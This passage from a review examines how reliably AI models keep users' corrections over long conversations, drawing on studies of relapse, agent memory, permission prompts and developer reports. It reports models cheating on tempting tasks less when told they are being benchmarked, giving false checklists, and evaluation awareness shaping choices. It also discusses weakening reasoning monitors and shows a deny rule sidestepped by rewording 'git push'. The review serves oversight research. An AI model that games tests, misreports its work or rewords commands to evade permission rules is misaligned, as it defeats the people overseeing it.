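The training method helps explain this. Stage 2 removed bad answers from the training data, so the model saw many examples of following rules but none marked wrong for following a withdrawn rule. Stage 3 added those examples, using 931 pairs and 17 minutes of training. When Varshney and Yadav used only pairs about breaking active rules, relapse rose to 28.4%. When they swapped the labels on half of the original pairs, relapse stayed at 24.2%, so extra training alone didn't cause the improvement.

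The drop in relapse from 24.6% to 9.4% overstates the benefit to a user, because the earlier training had created much of the problem. The final rate was only 3.6 points lower than the original model's. In a second training run, relapse fell from 12.4% to 9.7%, a difference that could be due to chance. The evidence was stronger for Qwen2.5-7B, where relapse fell from 23.0% to 14.4%.

Training also made Llama worse at other instruction tests. Its score fell from 72.5% to 66.0% on IFEval, a set of single-turn formatting rules, and from 40.0% to 33.6% on the third turn of Multi-IF. Averaging the original and trained weights recovered most of these losses and raised persistence to 88.5%, but relapse rose again to 15.2%.

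Only people who can train the model can use this approach, and it may matter less for stronger models, which never relapsed in Zhu's test.

### Correcting what an agent has saved

A correction must be stored in a note to survive into another conversation, and a mistaken note can survive the same way. Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember*, tested this with two programs for running personal agents, Hermes-Agent and OpenClaw. In one chat, a user made a questionable claim, such as that throwing things away is never the right way to deal with clutter. The agent could save notes, and then a new chat began without the earlier transcript.

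Across 16 models, later answers relied on the claim in 68.1% of cases when the agent had saved it and 35.6% when it hadn't. The rate without a saved note is above zero because a model can reach a similar answer from the new questions alone.

The researchers then tried several remedies on MiniMax-M3, with two turns of correction between the chats. The table shows how often later answers on the same subject still relied on the claim:

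| Remedy | Hermes-Agent | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.3% | 37.9% |
| The user takes back the claim in conversation | 33.6% | 35.1% |
| The user asks the agent to correct or delete the note | 30.3% | 31.6% |
| The agent must treat every saved note as unverified | 27.8% | 29.4% |

Asking the agent to edit its notes worked about twice as well as retracting the claim in the conversation. But about three quarters of the saved claims were still in the notes afterwards, so deletion can't fully explain the improvement, and a user who asks for an edit should check that the agent made it. Treating every note as unverified worked best against false claims, but it might also weaken legitimate corrections.

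Strongly instructing the agent before the first chat not to save the claim worked about as well as editing the notes later. The user's phrasing also affected whether the agent saved the claim. Hermes-Agent saved 74% of claims phrased as signed notes but only 23% of those phrased as personal opinions. This suggests that a user who wants an agent to save a correction should explicitly present it as something to keep.

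### Memory systems that return withdrawn rules

An accurate record of a withdrawal helps only if the software checks it when looking up memories. In *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) gave five memory systems an old policy and its replacement. For example, the old policy might let one reviewer approve a software release, while the new one forbids it.

Graphiti's default configuration and Mem0, when set to include expired records, returned the old policy every time and ranked it above the new one. Agents then took the unsafe action in 43.1% of 1,620 trials. Filtering out records marked as withdrawn, which Mem0 does by default, reduced this rate to zero. Telling the agent to disregard outdated facts reduced it only to 37.2%, because the retrieved text didn't indicate which policy was outdated.

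However, the filter works only if the system has marked the old record as withdrawn. When the researchers supplied the change as ordinary text, Mem0 and two other systems stored both policies in all nine scenarios without marking the old one. Graphiti marked it in four scenarios and Zep in six, but Zep didn't pass that information to applications. If a user changes a preference in conversation, the system could therefore keep both versions in memory.

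Shen and colleagues built a guard that also looks for contradictions between records and withholds the older one. An early version inferred which record was older from the order of the search results. With one system, it withheld the current policy and kept the old one, which raised the rate of unsafe actions from 0% to 100%. If the revised guard can't determine which record is older, it keeps both and reports the conflict.

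### Recording corrections that the user has accepted

In *Repair as Representational Work*, Sato (2026) proposes a ledger for people who build software with AI but may not be able to read the code. The proposal draws on published accounts by such users. One of them didn't discover that a rule about currency had disappeared until fractional amounts started showing up in the program.

The ledger would have four requirements:

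- A rule enters the ledger when the user confirms that an output follows it, not when the user first states it.
- Each entry includes the check that established this, or a label saying that no check exists.
- If a later version breaks the rule, the software tells the user in terms of what they can observe.
- The user can retire entries and see the turn at which each one began.

In the kitchen conversation, the software would add the ban on bullet points to the ledger once the user had approved the rewritten answer. ReBIND, by contrast, records a rule when the user states it. Waiting for approval gives the software an example of what the user meant, but the software might not record a correction if the user never explicitly approves the rewritten answer.

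Sato compared the four requirements with the documentation for ten existing instruction and memory features, including those in Claude Code, Copilot and Cursor, and two research prototypes. None met all four. The ten features had no documented way to pair a rule with a check or to report when a later output broke it. Sato did not test how the products behaved, and nobody has yet built or tested the proposed ledger.

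Sato's own experiment also shows that a correction may persist through a short conversation without extra measures. Claude Sonnet 5 and ChatGPT 5.5 had to store all amounts of money as whole numbers of cents, then handle another request before showing the full program. They kept the rule in all 15 trials that Sato could judge, and in 8 more where the other request was to reorganise the code. With 15 trials, the true failure rate could still be as high as 18%, and the final check came only two turns after the rule was given.

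The automatic check is probably the most useful part of the proposal for the kitchen user. A simple program could find the bullets at turn 24 and trigger a rewrite before the user saw the answer. There is no equally simple test for bluntness, so Sato's ledger would have to label a request to be blunt as unverified.

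## How far can a person rely on correcting a model in conversation?

In-conversation oversight means steering a model only by correcting it during the conversation. It works only if the model understands the correction, the correction stays in force, and the user notices any lapse. Most chat assistants have neither a ledger of corrections nor an automatic checker, so a user who has told the model to stop using bullets has to notice without help when they return.

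### Where corrections are dependable

Models usually understand a correction that says what to do. In SEQUOR, each new rule brought average accuracy back to about its first-turn level. Vague corrections work less well, as *SecondChance* found with feedback that located a mistake but didn't explain how to fix it. A model can also understand a correction and resist it, as Claude apparently did in most runs when a user reversed a decision about rehiring someone.

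Whether a correction lasts depends on the model and the length of the conversation. In SEQUOR, with one standing rule to follow, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite lost 11 or 12 points over fifty turns, while the average model lost 26. Stronger models did better in several other tests, including Qwen3-max in Zhu's programming test and GPT 5.5 when users revised details. Those tests were much shorter than SEQUOR, so they can't show how the same models would behave at turn 50.

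Restating a correction also adds little text. The kitchen correction takes about 25 tokens, so repeating it every five turns would lengthen the transcript by little more than 1%. But restating a correction doesn't always work, as the inbox experiment showed.

### Whether the user notices

The assumption that users notice lapses has the least support. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. The coding agent asked them for permission before running commands, and partway through each session the experimenters replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected the dangerous command 13.6% of the time. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. A classifier model that reviews each action before it runs blocked 89% of the same commands.

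Adding human review to the classifier would have raised the share of commands caught only from 89.0% to 89.6%, because the testers caught 6 of the 116 commands the classifier missed.

Anthropic sells the product and used these results to justify its new default. The testers also had no code of their own at risk, and those who reached 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest. Still, the result fits real use, where users approve 97% of permission requests. Most of those requests are probably harmless, but the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. They seem to examine one substantial proposal more carefully than a long series of small ones.

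Users can spot an unwanted bulleted list more easily than a dangerous command, and they may miss many other lapses, such as a missing warning or a slightly exceeded budget. The model may not report these lapses either, as the false checklists in DriftBench showed. A model that still follows one correction may also have dropped another, as Mistral Large 3 did when it went back to bullet points but never left out the incident number.

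### How often to check

If the chance of a lapse is h on every turn, the chance of at least one lapse in n turns is:

1 − (1 − h)^n

Suppose the user wants a risk below 5% that a lapse has happened since the last check. With h at 2%, the risk is 3.96% after two turns and 5.88% after three, so the user has to check every two turns. With h at 0.1%, every 51 turns is enough:

| Chance of a lapse per turn | Longest interval with a risk below 5% | Risk over that interval |
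|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2 turns | 3.96% |
| 0.6% | 8 turns | 4.70% |
| 0.25% | 20 turns | 4.88% |
| 0.1% | 51 turns | 4.97% |

The two middle rows are rough conversions of the SEQUOR results for the average model and for Flash Lite. They assume that compliance started at 100% and that a model never recovered after a lapse. Models do recover, so first lapses probably happen more often than these rates imply, and the safe intervals are probably shorter.

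Users can find lapses by checking for them, but checking doesn't prevent them. If a model has a 2% chance of lapsing on each turn, the chance of at least one lapse in 100 turns is 87%. That risk may be acceptable for a correction about bullet points, but not for a ban on emailing a client's name to a competitor.

The table also assumes that every check succeeds. Suppose instead that the user reads every answer but catches an ongoing lapse with probability c each time, and that the lapse continues until then. In a long conversation, the chance that an unnoticed lapse is under way after any given check settles at:

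(1 − c) × h / (1 − (1 − c) × (1 − h))

With h at 2% and c at 13.6%, the rate in Anthropic's experiment, a user who reads every answer would still have an unnoticed lapse 11% of the time. To meet the 5% target, the user would need to catch at least 28% of lapses. With h at 0.1%, the same user would have an unnoticed lapse only 0.6% of the time, so a more reliable model helps most when the user is inattentive.

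Few users could find out which lapse rate applies to them. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.1%, a user would need about 3,000 turns without a lapse. Even ruling out a rate of 2% would take about 150 such turns.

A constant rate also describes many corrections poorly, because the risk of a lapse can grow as a conversation goes on or jump at a single turn. The clearest case is compaction. In the coding sessions that Salle and colleagues studied, the next summary left out 36.8% of instructions about what not to do or change. At a constant risk of 0.1% per turn, a correction would take about 459 ordinary turns to reach the same chance of failure. This comparison counts every omitted rule as a lapse, although models sometimes comply without the rule. In such conversations, it makes more sense to check just after a compaction, or when a new request invites the old behaviour (as the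 contractor question did), than at even intervals.

### What developers say about long conversations

Developers have found that trained behaviour can also weaken in long conversations. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of its safety training "may degrade" as a conversation grew. ChatGPT might correctly point to a suicide hotline when someone first mentioned suicidal intent, but many messages later give an answer that violated its safeguards.

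If safeguards trained into a model's weights can weaken over a long conversation, a correction that exists only in the transcript is probably even less likely to last.

A week later, OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* that it would route sensitive conversations to reasoning models. By October, it had built a test from long conversations chosen because models were likely to fail on them. It estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that its latest models remained more than 95% reliable in longer conversations.

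OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports further gains in long conversations where the risk became clear only gradually. Safe responses improved by 50% in cases involving suicide or self-harm and by 16% in cases involving harm to others. The size of these gains is hard to judge without the starting rates, since a 50% improvement could be a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%. OpenAI also introduced safety summaries, short notes about earlier warning signs that ChatGPT can use in later chats. Like the ledgers described earlier, the summaries keep important information available after the original messages are gone.

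The statement most relevant to user corrections is about agents. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a model built to work on its own for very long periods. OpenAI had paused internal access to the model after seeing failures that its existing tests, designed for shorter tasks, had missed. It also found that its models were "worse at remembering instructions on long rollouts", meaning long runs of work. Training the model specifically to remember instructions kept it aligned for longer. OpenAI gave no figures for this, but the result suggests that persistence doesn't automatically improve with general ability and that developers can train for it. In addition to this training, OpenAI added a monitor that reviews the whole run and can pause it.

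### When a model suspects a test

The lapse rates in this calculation have to come from tests, and models may behave differently when they think they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude models a task designed to tempt them into cheating. Adding one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour lowered Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The result is tentative and comes from one artificial task, but it suggests that a test could make the newer model look more obedient than it is in ordinary use.

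A larger comparison by Hsu and Arnesen (2026), *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found a difference in the opposite direction. All six models responded worse to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's correct objective raised its score substantially, and telling it a wrong objective lowered the score.

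The two results may be compatible. The line peralice added mentioned that the benchmark measured behaviour, which hints at the objective as well as warning of a test. If so, the results of persistence tests depend on whether the model can guess their purpose. Users rarely set one formatting rule and then ask fifty scripted questions without commenting on the answers. A model that recognises the purpose might follow the rule more carefully than it would for the kitchen user, while a model that guesses wrongly might do worse.

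Models do act on guesses that they are being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes the November 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which describes how investigators examined the model's internal state during automated behaviour audits. They linked its awareness of a test to a concrete choice it made in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. As cheema points out, this doesn't show how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or whether it made the behaviour better or worse. A persistence score therefore can't simply be adjusted up or down to allow for it.

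Monitors that read a model's reasoning might reveal some of these guesses, but they may become less useful. In the UK AI Security Institute's pre-release tests of frontier models, many of the properties that let monitors catch misbehaviour were weakening, some faster than the institute had expected (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*).

One response is to make the tests more realistic. In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), researchers took real conversations, removed an older model's reply and had a new model write a replacement. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of these simulated conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ones and almost 100% of traditional tests. A tester could measure persistence this way by selecting conversations in which a user had given a correction and replacing a reply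 from many turns later.

This method would still miss any tendency a new model has to copy its own mistakes. OpenAI simulated only one reply at a time, so the earlier answers came from the older model and the new model had no earlier mistakes of its own to copy.

### Rules that software can enforce

Software can enforce some corrections without relying on the model's compliance. Claude Code, for example, checks each action the model proposes against permission rules before running it. A deny rule blocks the action, an ask rule requires the user's approval, and an allow rule lets the action run without approval. The software checks the rules in that order and applies the first match. Anthropic tells users that instructions in a prompt affect what the model tries to do but not what the software permits.

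The kitchen user could deny the assistant access to its email tool, which would remove the tool from the model's input. An agent with no way to delete emails could not have deleted them from Summer Yue's inbox, no matter what its summary left out. Permission changes can also take effect sooner than a chat message. In recent versions of Claude Code, a new permission rule applies from the model's next tool call, even while the agent is still working.

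Claude Code's classifier provides weaker enforcement of limits that a user states in conversation. If the user says not to upload code until they have reviewed it, the classifier blocks uploads. But Anthropic warns that compaction can remove the message that set the limit, so it recommends an ask or deny rule for a lasting guarantee. A limit in the project's instruction file would survive compaction, but the model could still break it.

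Permission rules can also miss commands they are meant to block. A rule against commands beginning with "git push", which uploads code, doesn't match the same command written as "git -C . push". For stricter control, Anthropic recommends a sandbox, which limits the files and network addresses a program can reach, no matter how the model words the command.

What software can enforce depends on whether it can recognise a violation:

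| Correction | Control outside the model | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Never delete my emails | Remove the agent's permission to delete | Also blocks deletions the user wants |
| Ask before contacting a contractor | Require approval for every message | The user may approve without reading |
| Never mention the client's name | Search every draft for the name | A description could still identify the client |
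| No bullet points | Search every answer and request a rewrite | The first version may already be on screen |
| Be blunt | Have a judge model score the tone | The judge makes errors |

Approval steps also depend on users paying attention. If the kitchen assistant asks permission for every search and saved note, the user may be approving requests automatically by the time it asks to email a contractor. Users would have more attention for each request if the system blocked actions that should never happen and asked only about a few consequential ones. The assistant could also present the complete list of contractors and draft messages as a single plan, since users reject plans much more often than individual commands.
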